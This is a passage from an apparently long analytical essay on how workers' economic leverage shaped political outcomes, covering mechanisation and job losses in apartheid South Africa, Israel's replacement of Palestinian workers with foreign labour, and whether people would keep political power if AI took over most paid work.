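Each change in maize farming made the next one easier. While maize still travelled in sacks, farmers needed strong men at harvest time, and could find enough of them only in the homelands. Silos ended that need, so farmers who bought a combine could manage without teams from the homelands. Combines also encouraged farmers to plant rows three feet apart instead of seven. A tractor could no longer pass between the rows to loosen the soil for hoeing, so farmers turned to weedkiller.

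Seasonal jobs in the six districts fell from about 105,000 in 1968 to between 40,000 and 45,000 in 1981. Michael de Klerk attributes 37 per cent of the loss to combines, 32 per cent to weedkiller and 7 per cent to bulk delivery. He attributes the remaining 24 per cent to a change that required no new machine, as farmers began threshing everything in one place instead of hauling the threshing machine from field to field.

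Permanent jobs fell much less, from about 30,000 in 1969 to 26,000 in 1978, according to census figures. Farmers were reluctant to dismiss people who had worked for them for years. But the average farm grew from 664 to 1,155 hectares, and farmers who bought a neighbour's land often did not keep the neighbour's workers.

### Where the families went

The survey did not trace the people who lost their jobs, so Michael de Klerk used wage and employment statistics to infer where they went. He thinks most of the men found other work, because mines, factories and building firms were hiring in the early 1970s. The mines recruited 6,000 men in the Bophuthatswana homeland in 1970 and 33,000 in 1976.

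Women had fewer choices. They had always made up the core of the reaping teams, and outside farming they could expect little but domestic service or informal trade. In 1968 two-thirds of the seasonal harvest workers came from Bophuthatswana, but by 1981 at most 44 per cent did. The wives and children of permanent farm workers took most of the remaining jobs. Many families in the homelands therefore stayed where they were and lost part of their income, and those who depended on a woman's wages lost the most.

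On the farms, families often kept one member in permanent work while younger members looked for jobs in town. Elsewhere the government removed whole families to the homelands. Michael de Klerk found few such removals from farms in the western Transvaal, so his survey probably understates how far mechanisation uprooted people in other regions.

These changes also affected bargaining power. When farmers needed men who could lift sacks all day, they had to go to homeland communities and negotiate. Once they no longer needed such men, they could rely on people who already lived on the farm and would find it hard to refuse. The remaining drivers and mechanics gained power because towns wanted their skills. Many farmers approved of a local training school but hesitated to send their workers to its driving and maintenance courses, because workers with licences tended to leave.

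### Gold and coal

The mines lost most of their jobs later than the maize farms did. The table uses Chamber of Mines figures that the NUM submitted to a government commission on labour policy in 1995. They cover workers of all races at the Chamber's member mines.

| | Gold workers | Gold mines' working profit (billion rand) | Coal workers | Coal sold (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 513,832 | 6.8 | 71,851 | 105 |
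| 1986 | 534,255 | 7.7 | 69,903 | 108 |
| 1987 | 530,574 | 6.5 | 64,229 | 103 |
| 1988 | 515,739 | 6.7 | 59,075 | no figure |
| 1989 | 505,262 | 5.0 | 57,554 | 104 |
| 1990 | 473,684 | 3.7 | 55,652 | 104 |
| 1991 | 424,250 | 3.8 | 48,729 | 101 |
| 1992 | 392,548 | 3.6 | 45,564 | 103 |
| 1993 | 362,491 | 5.5 | 30,135 | 103 |
| 1994 | 356,555 | 6.1 | 27,292 | no figure |

Machines are the most likely cause of the job losses in coal. Between 1985 and 1993 sales hardly changed while the workforce fell by 58 per cent, so output per worker more than doubled. But the workforce fell by a third in 1993 alone, which looks too sudden for machinery to explain. The mines may have handed some work to contractors, whose employees the Chamber might not have counted.

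Gold, by contrast, is hard to mine with large machines because its reefs are mostly thin and deep. In its 1993 census of mining, the Central Statistical Service found that gold and uranium mines cut their workforce by 23 per cent between 1990 and 1993 while also spending less on new assets. This suggests that machinery was not replacing the workers.

The gold mines faced a weak gold price and rising costs. From 1986 to 1990 their revenue rose by 14 per cent, while working costs rose by 81 per cent and consumer prices by 72 per cent. Poorer ore made this worse. In 1970, when South Africa produced 1,000 tonnes of gold a year, each tonne of ore held 13.7 grams, according to Engineering News' *SA's 112 000 gold mineworkers earn R30bn yearly*. By about 1990 the yield was roughly 5 grams, so miners had to bring up some 200,000 tonnes of rock for each tonne of gold, up from 73,000 in 1970. South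 Africa's share of world gold output fell from 68 per cent in 1970 to 26 per cent in 1990 and 8 per cent in 2010, according to *Reflections on South Africa's Gold Mining Crisis* (2017).

The mass dismissals during the 1987 strike explain little of the decline. The companies fired about 50,000 people, but employment that year fell by fewer than 4,000, so they must have rehired or replaced most of them. Even if the strike caused the whole fall between 1986 and 1988, it would account for only about a tenth of the jobs lost by 1994.

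Gold mining jobs continued to decline under democracy. Engineering News' *Gold mining sheds 80% of its workers in 35 years* reports that gold mines employed 217,000 workers in 2000 and 94,000 in 2023. Platinum mines added nearly 100,000 jobs between 1988 and 2023, which made up for less than a quarter of the gold jobs lost over that period.

### Why employers bought machines when so many people wanted work

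Government policy helped to keep hiring from becoming cheaper than buying machines, even though so many people were looking for work that wages might have been expected to fall. It made machines cheap, and until 1986 the pass laws kept many unemployed people away from the towns where they could have offered to work for less.

Nattrass and Seekings report that the cost of capital relative to labour fell by about half between the 1960s and the early 1980s, partly because interest rates were lower than inflation. If a farmer borrowed 30,000 rand for a year at 9 per cent to buy a machine while prices rose by 12 per cent, he repaid 32,700 rand. At the prices when he took out the loan, that was worth about 29,200 rand, less than he had borrowed. Employers could not get a similar discount on wages.

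Tax breaks do not appear to have been a major reason for mechanisation on the maize farms. From 1977 farmers could deduct the full price of a machine from their taxable income in the year they bought it. Almost all the farmers in Michael de Klerk's survey said this had played no significant part in their decision to mechanise, and most of the change came before 1977. Manufacturers also received generous investment subsidies, and a 1967 law limited how many Africans they could employ in some industries and urban areas.

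Meanwhile wages were rising. Black gold miners' average pay, after inflation, was three and a half times as high in 1980 as in 1970. Permanent farm workers' real pay rose about two and a half times between 1970 and 1981, although Michael de Klerk warns that either his own estimate or the official ones may be wrong. But when he asked farmers why they had mechanised the harvest, the most common reason was that they could not find workers, and high wages came last of seven reasons.

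He was cautious about this answer, because South African farmers had complained of labour shortages for generations. He calculated that a combine was cheaper than hand reaping for any farm that harvested more than 250 tonnes, as about 90 per cent of the farms did in 1968. Most farmers could therefore have saved money by switching years earlier. He concluded that rising urban wages and larger farms determined when farmers switched, but that new foreign technology was the underlying cause.

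Farmers also wanted more control over the work, and fewer workers were easier to supervise. In 1973 an official commission said that white agriculture should "gradually be made less dependent on non-white labour", as Simbi and Aliber record. Factory owners had similar motives, and manufacturers surveyed in 1991 most often gave "labour problems" as their reason for using more machinery. Black unions had made workers harder to dismiss or ignore, so some employers hired fewer of them.

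### Did the majority win through being needed?

The unemployment rate measures how many people employers can do without, but they may still depend heavily on the people they employ. So even if unemployment was rising while white rule gave way, it doesn't follow that the majority won despite being needed less.

Suppose a country has 7 million workers and 6.5 million jobs, so unemployment is 7 per cent. If the population grows until there are 10 million workers but the number of jobs stays the same, unemployment reaches 35 per cent. A general strike would still stop as much production as before, but employers would have 3.5 million possible replacements instead of 500,000. If those people have the right skills, they can fill more than half the jobs, which reduces the strikers' leverage. The reduction is much smaller if they lack those skills.

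The South African figures are closer to this example than to one in which employers needed fewer workers every year. In the NUM's tables, the number of Black gold miners peaked at 484,541 in 1986, the year before the big strike. In 1989, when the government was preparing to legalise the ANC, the gold mines still employed 458,000. Factories employed 777,000 Black workers (apparently counting only Africans), about as many as in 1981. Gold mining's steepest job losses came after the ANC was legal. Farming is the main exception. Another is the state electricity company, Eskom, which cut its Black workforce from 40,400 in 1985 to 29,400 in 1989.

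Jobs had also become less evenly spread. Migrant miners used to take long breaks between contracts, so several men might share one job. From the late 1970s the mines kept a smaller, better-paid group of men who worked continuously and lost their jobs if they stayed away. Many people who had worked for part of the year now had no work at all. Nattrass and Seekings think this is why mass unemployment became so visible in the 1970s, although the total shortage of work had not grown much.

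As a result, the workforce was harder to replace, which helped the unions organise. But more people were also looking for work, and this helped Anglo American break the 1987 strike. The majority therefore won partly because employers needed its labour, but the workers they needed most were a shrinking part of it. Unemployed people contributed through the township revolt and the boycotts instead. If the government had held out until 2000, the gold workforce would have been less than half its 1988 size, and miners would have had much less power to threaten export earnings.

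### Insiders and outsiders

Nattrass and Seekings argue that the unions' success helped divide Black South Africans into employed "insiders" and jobless "outsiders". From the early 1980s Black unions joined the industrial councils, where employers and white unions had long negotiated wages and benefits. The government could extend a council's minimum wage to every firm in the industry, including those that had taken no part in the talks.

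Large employers often welcomed minimum wages, because these stopped small firms from undercutting them with cheaper labour. Union members gained protection from the millions who might have worked for less. But some small firms that would have hired many low-paid workers closed or never opened, and the firms that remained used more machinery. On this account, Black unions used minimum wages to protect their members from competition with the unemployed, much as white workers had once used the colour bar to protect their wages from cheaper Black labour.

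The unions had a reasonable case against lower wages. In 1989 a group linked to them calculated a living wage at 1,140 rand a month, and most COSATU members earned less. Unemployed people often depended on a relative who had a job, so lower wages would have hurt some of them too.

Union bargaining and minimum wages explain only part of the unemployment. Mass unemployment was already visible in the mid-1970s, before Black unions sat on any industrial council. Commercial farms cut 140,000 regular jobs between 1988 and 1998, about a fifth of the total, when they had no legal minimum wage. Minimum wages probably made it harder for unemployed people to find work later, but cheap capital, slow growth and the loss of land had already put many of them out of work.

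Farm workers won legal protection just as farmers were learning to do without them, and the new political rights may have led some to lose their jobs. Simbi and Aliber suspected that farmers were dismissing permanent workers mainly because they feared that residents would acquire rights to the land, and because they found workers harder to manage once the state protected them. Simbi and Aliber call their own fieldwork "quick and dirty", so this explanation is plausible but not established.

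### What the vote gave people without jobs

Democracy did not end mass unemployment. In the third quarter of 2026, 8.6 million people were unemployed, an official rate of 33.7 per cent (SAnews, *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter*, 2026). The rate was 47.3 per cent among people aged 15 to 34, and 44 per cent overall when the count includes others who want work, such as those who have given up looking (IT-Online, *Small increase in unemployment for Q3*, 2026). The survey's methods changed in 2025, so small differences from earlier years mean little (Stats SA, *Beyond the Unemployment Rate*). But the long-term unemployed rose from 66.9 per cent of all unemployed people at the end of 2015 to 79.7 per cent ten years later (Creamer Media, *Unemployment rate improves to 31.4%*, 2026), an increase too large to dismiss this way.

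Elected governments have provided cash on a large scale. The numbers below are for the end of March 2026, from The Citizen's *Here's how many people in South Africa rely on social grants* (2026). The monthly values are for 2026/27, from SAnews' *Social grants to increase* (2026).

| Grant | Number | Rand a month |
|---|---|---|
| Child support | 12.6 million | 580 |
| Old age | 4.2 million | 2,400 |
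| Disability | 1.1 million | 2,400 |
| Other permanent grants | 1.0 million | 580 to 2,420 |
| Social Relief of Distress, for adults with little or no income | 7.8 million | 370 |

South Africa pays about 26.6 million social grants in a population of some 63 million. In 2006 it paid about 12 million, according to GroundUp's *Here's How Many People Receive a Sassa Grant* (2026). GroundUp's *Sassa to Spend R290-Billion On Social Grants This Year* (2026) reports that spending has grown by 86 per cent after inflation since 2006.

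These figures are good evidence that votes can partly replace labour leverage. Most grants go to children, pensioners and disabled people, who have no employer to strike against. The number of grants more than doubled after 2006, while the gold mines were still cutting jobs. Under white rule, the state paid African pensioners much less than white ones for decades, and it equalised the rates only in 1993, as majority rule approached.

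But the amounts are small, and adults who are able to work get the least. The distress grant was 350 rand when the government introduced it during the Covid pandemic in 2020, and it has risen by only 20 rand since, far less than inflation. Before the pandemic, most unemployed adults without children got nothing. Grants take up 11.2 per cent of government spending, the same share as in 2006.

The distress grant is also less secure than the others. Ministers have extended it repeatedly, most recently to March 2028. President Ramaphosa had announced that it would become permanent, but GroundUp's *SRD Grant Extended for Another Year* (2026) notes that the finance minister did not mention this in his October 2026 budget statement. About 500 people marched to parliament that day. COSATU joined them and asked for the grant to rise with inflation, so unionised workers do sometimes campaign for the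 unemployed.

In January 2025 the High Court struck down some of the rules that decide who qualifies for the grant. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case in August 2026 but had not given judgment by late October. If the ruling stands, between 3 million and 13 million more people could qualify, and the Treasury estimates that the yearly cost could double to about 74 billion rand. These people came closer to a grant through a court ruling that their elected government opposed, rather than through an election.

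Grants do more than soften exclusion, because they give millions of families a regular income that no employer can withdraw. But they have not given unemployed people the say in the terms of work, or the wage that could support a household, that strikes gave union members.

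## What happened when Israel replaced Palestinian workers?

Israel captured the West Bank and the Gaza Strip in the war of June 1967 and has since decided which Palestinians living there may enter Israel. They cannot vote for Israel's parliament, but for decades tens of thousands of them built its houses and picked its crops. From 1993 the government shut many of them out and let employers hire people from Asia and eastern Europe instead. The history of these workers shows how much leverage workers keep when their rulers can replace them. It does not settle the disagreement among lawyers and politicians about whether "apartheid" is the right word for Israel's rule over the territories.

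### The workers before 1993

The table's counts of Palestinian workers come from *Palestinian Labor Migration to Israel since Oslo and Beyond* (Farsakh 2002), and its approximate numbers of permits for workers from abroad come from *Incorporating Migrant Workers into the Israeli Labour Market?* (Rosenhek 2006).

| | Palestinians working in Israel | Share of all employed Palestinians in the territories | Permits for foreign workers |
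|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 20,600 | 12% | |
| 1980 | 75,100 | 35% | |
| 1987 | 108,900 | 39% | |
| 1992 | 115,600 | 36% | |
| 1993 | 84,000 | 27% | 10,000 |
| 1995 | 51,900 | 17% | 70,000 |
| 1996 | 54,000 | 15% | 95,000 |
| 1998 | 110,400 | 22% | 80,000 |
| 2000 | 136,100 | 22% | 70,000 |

The count of Palestinian workers excludes East Jerusalem until 1993 and includes it afterwards, so the figure for 2000 may not be a true record high. Gaza depended on Israeli jobs more than the West Bank did. In 1987, 46 per cent of Gaza's workers held such jobs, compared with 36 per cent of the West Bank's.

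Israel's dependence on Palestinian workers was narrower than South Africa's on black workers. In the late 1980s Palestinians held about 7 per cent of jobs in Israel, but they made up between a third and a half of its building workers, depending on the estimate, and nearly half of its hired farm workers. About half of the Palestinians with registered jobs in Israel worked in construction and a fifth in industry, according to MERIP's *New Data on Palestinian Workers in Israel* (1983). Palestinians typically earned 20 to 40 per cent less than Israelis in the same job.

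### How strikes pushed employers to look elsewhere

In December 1987 Palestinians began the first intifada, an uprising against Israeli military rule. Its leaders called frequent general strikes, during which workers stayed at home. Farsakh's yearly average fell only slightly, to 105,000 workers in 1989, but it does not show how many days people missed.

Palestinian workers' strikes cost Israeli employers money, but also gave them a reason to find workers who would not strike, especially on farms, where crops could not be left unpicked. In the Los Angeles Times' *Palestinians Likely to Find Jobs Gone When They Return to Israel* (1995), Noam Yaakoba, who grew artichokes and peaches in southern Israel, said that years of periodic strikes, followed by attacks inside Israel, had taken their toll. He would not rehire two Palestinians he described as "almost part of the family". His neighbour Uzi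 Nevo had replaced six Palestinians with three Thais, who lived in a trailer on his land and, he said, would work 16 hours a day.

### Closures, permits and foreign recruits

From 1991 a Palestinian needed a permit to work in Israel, which required army clearance and a request from an employer. In March 1993 Palestinian attackers killed 15 Israelis, and Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin closed the territories. The government later eased the closure but never entirely lifted it, and again stopped nearly all movement after further attacks. Farsakh counted 386 days of closure between 1993 and 2000 in one 2002 article and 484 in another, or roughly seven to nine weeks a year.

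The permits also became harder to get. After 1993 the government gave them only to married men over 28, for two months at a time and for one named firm. The rules were looser for jobs in Israeli settlements inside the territories, where workers could be 18 and single (Farsakh, *Palestinian Labor Flows to the Israeli Economy*, 2002).

The government first paid subsidies to attract Israelis to the empty jobs. Real wages in construction rose by 4.6 per cent between 1992 and 1993, while wages in general fell slightly. Building contractors wanted cheaper workers. JTA's *Israel May Invite Foreign Workers to Replace the Absent Palestinians* (1993) reports that they told parliament's finance committee they were losing a great deal of money and that housing would cost more. Within about a month of the closure, the labour minister, Ora Namir, had dropped her opposition to foreign workers. Farmers also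 demanded foreign workers, and the housing and agriculture ministries supported both groups.

Most of the builders who arrived came from Romania, Turkey and China, and nearly all the farm workers from Thailand. They cost employers less than Palestinians did. At a wage of $500 a month, a legal Palestinian worker would have cost a contractor about $635, because pension contributions and other benefits added about 27 per cent. A foreign worker had no right to most of these benefits and would have cost about $505, plus housing. Foreign workers also lost their right to stay in Israel if they left their employer, which made it hard for them to bargain. In 2006 Israel's High Court called this rule a "modern version of slavery" and told the government to replace it.

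By February 1995 the contractors' association was saying it hoped never to need Palestinians again. From 1996 Benjamin Netanyahu's new government tried to cut the number of foreign workers and bring Palestinians back. Contractors and farmers campaigned against this with demonstrations and newspaper advertisements, arguing that any new closure would leave them without workers.

### Security or separation?

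Attacks explain the timing of the closures. In January 1995, the government banned workers from the territories after two suicide bombers killed 21 people at a bus stop. But fear of attacks did not require Israel to replace Palestinian workers permanently, since the government could have reopened the border when violence fell, as it had done before.

Rosenhek gives more weight to a policy of separation. Rabin thought peace required Israelis and Palestinians to live apart, and in February 1995 he appointed officials to plan for this (Los Angeles Times, 1995). Rosenhek also argues that employers who had lost their Palestinian workers might have turned against the peace process if they had not been able to hire foreign workers. David Bartram's *Foreign workers in Israel* (1998) considers the economy's long reliance on workers without citizenship and the political decisions that let foreign workers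 in.

Security could also be a reason to employ Palestinians. In 1997 a senior army officer said that the defence establishment strongly opposed recruiting more foreign workers because it wanted Palestinians to be able to earn a living. In 1995 Rabin had readmitted about 15,000 workers because he feared that economic collapse in Gaza would strengthen radical groups. He said Israel had "hardly any need" of their labour, so what leverage they had came from the threat of disorder.

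Farsakh adds a third motive, land. Israel had fewer than 5,000 settlers in Gaza in 1992 and fenced it off effectively. In the West Bank, including East Jerusalem, the number of settlers grew from 246,000 to 350,000 between 1992 and 1999, and the border stayed porous. After 1997, fewer than 40 per cent of the West Bank Palestinians working for Israeli firms had permits. Attacks best explain when the government shut Palestinians out, and the aim of separation explains why it brought in other workers. The settlements help explain why it never separated fully from the West Bank.

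### What the Palestinians lost

According to the World Bank, wages from Israel had provided 30 per cent of income in the West Bank and almost 40 per cent in Gaza. Unemployment was below 7 per cent in both places before 1993, but in 1996 it was about 20 per cent in the West Bank and 33 per cent in Gaza. Output per person in the territories fell by 15 per cent between 1992 and 1996, partly because closures stopped goods as well as workers.

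Palestinians also lost bargaining power. In April 1993 the government gave more than 4,000 building workers permits during the closure, but some did not turn up, apparently because other Palestinians had pressed them to stay away until it ended. Contractors were short of workers, and they responded to this labour boycott by asking for foreigners. A closure did as much damage to employers as a general strike of equal length, and the government had shown that it would accept that damage, so a Palestinian threat to stay at home now had little force.

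### Why the replacement was incomplete

In 1995 the contractors' spokesman predicted that at most 25,000 building jobs would be open to Palestinians even if the border reopened fully. By 1998 Palestinians again made up more than a quarter of construction workers, slightly more than foreign workers did. Large firms got most of the foreign workers, so small firms went back to Palestinian subcontractors, who spoke Hebrew and supplied men for as long as a job lasted. Palestinians also went home at night, while foreign workers might settle in Israel. Bartram warned in *Foreign workers, refugees and prospects for an Israeli-Palestinian agreement* (2000) that many officially temporary workers showed signs of staying.

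The second intifada, which began in September 2000, reduced the number of Palestinians working in Israel to fewer than 40,000 by June 2001. Permits for foreigners rose to about 100,000 by the end of that year, although in 1997 officials had aimed for only 16,000 legal foreign workers by 2002.

Palestinian employment then recovered again. The Bank of Israel's *Expansion of Palestinian Employment in Israel and Its Characteristics* estimates that the number of West Bank workers doubled in four years to about 92,000 in 2014. It attributes the increase to a government decision to supply more workers to builders and farmers and to help the Palestinian economy. The total passed 130,000 in 2019, according to Al-Shabaka's *Israel's Violations of Palestinian Workers' Rights*. By 2022 more than a fifth of employed Palestinians worked in Israel, as Ritz-Jack and Mills (2026) report in *Palestinians out,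 foreign workers in*.

These workers were numerous but in a weak position. Many bought their permits from brokers for about 2,000 shekels a month. The Bank of Israel found that workers who did so earned 10,100 shekels on average, compared with 7,800 for those who got permits legally, so the fee took nearly all of the difference. The bank urged the government to stop tying each worker to one employer, according to Arab News' *Israel's central bank urges government to ease rules on Palestinian workers*. Workers were unlikely to lead strikes when losing their jobs could also mean losing their permits.

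### After October 2023

On 7 October 2023 fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, killed nearly 1,200 people in southern Israel. Israel then cancelled the work permits of nearly 150,000 Palestinians and had let only about 7,000 return by July 2025, according to Arab News' *How the West Bank barrier became a perilous obstacle to work*. Industry sources cited in JNS's *War-driven labor shortage pushes Israel toward Asian workers* gave a higher prewar figure of 190,000 Palestinians working in Israel, half of them in construction.

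The Times of Israel's *Shortage of Palestinian workers at Israeli building sites leaves hole* reported that home building fell by 95 per cent and economic output by 19 per cent at the end of 2023. These look like annual rates, which project one quarter's fall over a whole year. If so, home building fell by about half in that quarter and output by about 5 per cent. The absence of Palestinian workers explains only part of this, because the army had also called up hundreds of thousands of reservists. In 2024, with 40 per cent of construction still shut, the Bank of Israel's head of research expected the stoppage to cost the economy 2 to 3 per cent of output.

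The government then recruited abroad faster than ever, especially in India. Some 86,000 foreign workers arrived in about 22 months, half of them for construction, according to JNS's *More than 85,000 foreign workers have arrived in Israel*. These roughly 43,000 builders were fewer than half as many as the 95,000 Palestinians who had gone. Calcalist reports that a government resolution capped foreign workers at 3.3 per cent of the population, about 335,900 people, and that its explanatory notes described dependence on Palestinians as a source of economic instability. By August 2026 Israel had a record 250,000 foreign workers, with and without permits (The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces housing crisis due to reliance on foreign workers*).

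The replacement mostly worked, but it took about two years. The Bank of Israel's *Annual Report 2025* finds that additional Israeli and foreign workers largely made up for the loss of Palestinian labour. Construction was still short of workers and below its prewar level, although builders were starting an unusually large number of homes. Assaf Adiv, who heads an association that represents Palestinian workers, argues in *The Construction Industry in Israel* (2026) that the sudden change in workforce has made building sites more dangerous.

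Palestinians in the West Bank had far less to fall back on. The International Labour Organization estimated in June 2024 that unemployment there was 32 per cent. Adiv told Arab News that tens of thousands now worked in Israel without permits. The main Palestinian union federation has recorded at least 50 deaths and more than 38,000 arrests among people trying to reach their jobs. In October 2026, about 18,000 Palestinians still worked legally in Israeli factories and industrial zones in the West Bank, according to *Arab workers to bear the brunt of new anti-Israel trade restrictions* (2026), an article in World Israel News, which opposes those restrictions.

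In August 2026 the Palestinian network Raya reported that a freeze on foreign recruitment had raised hopes that Palestinians would return to jobs in Israel, but that a general return was still a long way off. From January 2027 Indian and Sri Lankan builders may enter only through official channels (The Jerusalem Post, *Foreign worker ban threatens to raise housing costs*). In early December contractors were still fighting this rule, saying it would delay projects and raise costs (Lanka Newspapers, *Israeli Construction Industry Sounds Alarm Over Proposed Ban on Private Hiring*, 2026).

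### Israel and South Africa compared

In 1987 about 1.4 million Palestinians lived in the West Bank and Gaza, according to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body, and Israel had about 4.4 million people, including those in East Jerusalem. Israel therefore had about three people for every Palestinian under military rule, and Israelis could do most of their country's work themselves. South Africa in 1996 had about seven Africans for every white person, or eight Black people if Coloured and Indian South Africans are included. The gap between the Israeli and Palestinian populations has since narrowed, with about 5.5 million Palestinians in the two territories and some 10 million people in Israel, a fifth of them Palestinian citizens.

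South Africa's mines also hired foreign workers, who worked alongside South African miners but could not have replaced the whole African workforce. Replacing it around 1970 would have required some 4 million people, nearly a fifth of the population. Israel had to replace fewer than 200,000 workers, about 2 per cent of its population, and could recruit them from much larger and poorer countries. Farsakh compares the Palestinian areas to South Africa's homelands, but stresses that Palestinian labour never mattered as much to Israel as African labour did to white South Africa.

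Black South Africans demanded citizenship and votes in the country where they worked, whereas most Palestinian leaders have asked for a state of their own. In principle, that should be easier to concede because Israelis would keep their majority. But Israel would have to give up land and military control, and employing Palestinians gave Israeli employers no direct interest in either concession. Rabin's government signed its first agreement with the Palestine Liberation Organization in September 1993, a year after the number of Palestinians working in Israel reached a record high. The uprising before the agreement had included strikes, but by the time of the signing the government was already letting in foreign workers.

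South African business leaders eventually called for political reform because they could not get labour peace without it, whereas Israeli contractors who ran short of workers could ask the government for more visas for foreign workers.

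## Would people keep any political leverage if machines did their work?

The foreign workers who replaced Palestinians in Israel also needed wages and could, in principle, have organised. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) worry about a more thorough replacement, in which machines do most of the work people are now paid to do. They argue that ordinary people would then lose political influence as well as wages.

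### The argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and firms and governments need people as workers, customers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The paper argues that the second reason may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, it credits states' need for educated workers and willing soldiers with much of the spread of schooling and political rights.

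AI could weaken each of these ties. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and automated police would not refuse orders, as human police sometimes do. Nobody would have to plan this, because a firm or government that kept people in jobs machines did better would fall behind its rivals. Welfare payments would not fully solve the problem, because the government would have economic leverage over people who lived on them instead of paying taxes.

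*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares income from AI with income from oil. Governments that depend on oil have less reason to educate their people, because schools do not increase oil income. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine would take a shift towards the Norwegian or Saudi pattern as a sign that the curse had begun. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because it will not run out and could also replace the officials and soldiers whom an oil state still needs.

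The best-known version of this argument comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In an interview with Axios' *Behind the Curtain* published on 28 May 2025, he said that the balance of power in a democracy depends on "the average person having leverage through creating economic value". Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* repeats the remark but attributes it only to "a certain AI CEO". Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, restated the point and added that a few people might become rich enough to control government policy, which he feared was already starting to happen.

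Amodei sells the technology he warns about, so his warning that it can replace workers also advertises it. Butterick, a lawyer who is suing AI companies, argues that their main selling point is replacing workers. In the same interview, Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. By May 2026 he was stressing that companies could choose to do more with the same staff, according to Fortune (2026).

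South African history supports only part of the argument, because employers' need for African workers was also a reason to deny them rights. Rulers who no longer needed workers would lose that reason to coerce them and one of their reasons to listen to them.

### How far replacement had gone by late 2026

AI had replaced few workers by late 2026. The share of US firms using it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census Bureau survey figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). That month the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported no widespread displacement, but found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Anthropic reports much higher figures, but they are its own and cover one unusual company. It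 says its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026 and, under human supervision, "led" 26 per cent of its AI research work in August, an estimate Anthropic made using its own models.

The people who build AI are still scarce, and some have tried to use their position. In July 2026 employees of AI companies issued an appeal, which their employers had more reason to heed than a petition from workers they could easily replace. *The Intelligence Curse* describes how technology firms compete for scarce employees with high pay, share options and free meals, but notes that AI's progress in programming has begun to change this. The leverage of people who build AI resembles that of the drivers and mechanics on South Africa's mechanised maize farms, who gained bargaining power while most harvest workers lost their jobs.

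### Automation and the cost of repression

In the earlier example from Acemoglu and Robinson's model, 14 rich people receive 700 of the 1,000 rand that 100 people earn each week. Democracy would cost the rich 25 per cent of their income. If repression costs them 20 per cent in lost production and 8 per cent for police and soldiers, they give up power.

Now suppose machines do nearly all the work and the rich own them. For simplicity, total income stays at 1,000 rand, but the 86 poor people receive only 50 rand between them. The tax rate under democracy is the same as before. A revolution still destroys 60 per cent of income, but it may now fail, and a failed revolution leaves the poor with nothing.

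| | People do the work | Machines do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Production that the rich lose through repression | 20% of their income | none |
| Police and soldiers | 8% | 8%, or perhaps 3% if automated |
| Total cost of repression | 28% | 8%, or perhaps 3% |
| Cost of democracy to the rich | 25% | 26% |
| Chance of success above which revolt is worth trying | 75% | 12.5% |

With these invented figures, automation makes repression affordable mainly because production no longer stops. Cheaper policing lowers the cost further, but the rich would choose repression even at the old price of policing.

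The last row of the table suggests the opposite. People with almost no income have little to lose, so even a one-in-eight chance of winning makes revolt worthwhile. With a 30 per cent chance of winning, the poor could together expect 120 rand a week from a revolution, compared with the 50 they have now. The rich could prevent it with grants of 70 rand a week, much less than the 250 rand democracy would cost them. If automated surveillance and weapons cut the chance below one in eight, the rich would not need to pay anything.

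Automated policing matters so much to the argument because an uprising in an automated economy would have to threaten the rulers themselves. South Africa's township revolt never had much chance of overthrowing the government, but it worked by disrupting production and frightening lenders. If machines did the work, an uprising would disrupt production much less.

### What people could still use

Unlike apartheid South Africa, most democracies already let all adults vote, so people who lost their work to machines could still vote. Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025) quotes the conservative activist Charlie Kirk predicting that job losses from AI would be a top issue in the 2028 American election. South Africa's social grants show that voters without jobs can win some income, and its courts have sometimes backed claimants against the government. But *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is sceptical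 that democracies can control AI companies, because people with equal votes already have very unequal influence. It adds that those with the most influence often avoid paying their share of tax.

Ownership could give people an income without a job. Norway's state oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen. Amodei has suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3 per cent on what AI companies earn each time someone uses a model (companies often charge by the token, a small unit of text). He imagines AI and related companies earning about $3 trillion a year. If the tax covered all of that, it would raise $90 billion, or about $265 a year for each American. The tax could replace wages only if its rate or the companies' revenue were many times higher.

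Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, also favour a token tax and want governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to do so. Governments would collect it where people use AI, so countries without AI companies of their own would get some of the money. A future government could repeal the tax or spend the money on itself. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away, though only while courts protected them.

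A few people without jobs could still carry out sabotage, and an automated economy would depend on power lines and computing centres that they could damage. But MK's sabotage did little economic harm in South Africa, and the police quickly caught or killed its members. Better surveillance would make sabotage harder still, and attacks would give rulers a reason to expand surveillance.

Foreign governments and companies could still withhold things that rulers needed. Irwin and colleagues note that a few rich countries hold most of the advanced chips for AI, and other countries have to rent access. That gives the chips' owners leverage over other governments, much as foreign banks had over South Africa. This leverage helps citizens only if the owners want to use it for them or have reason to fear unrest, as the banks did in 1985.

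Rulers might also disagree among themselves. According to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026), some of the richest Americans have proposed remedies for inequality caused by AI, to prevent a populist revolt. Amodei tells other billionaires that if they don't support a good tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". So fear of unrest still had some effect in 2026. But South African business turned against apartheid after years of disruption. Owners whose machines kept running would have less reason to break with the government.

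Human soldiers and police would be another source of division as long as rulers needed them. The Bophuthatswana mutiny of 1994 showed how quickly such forces can change sides. Kulveit and colleagues argue that there is a limit to how badly governments can mistreat the people they recruit their forces from, and that automation would remove it.

### Is oil a good guide?

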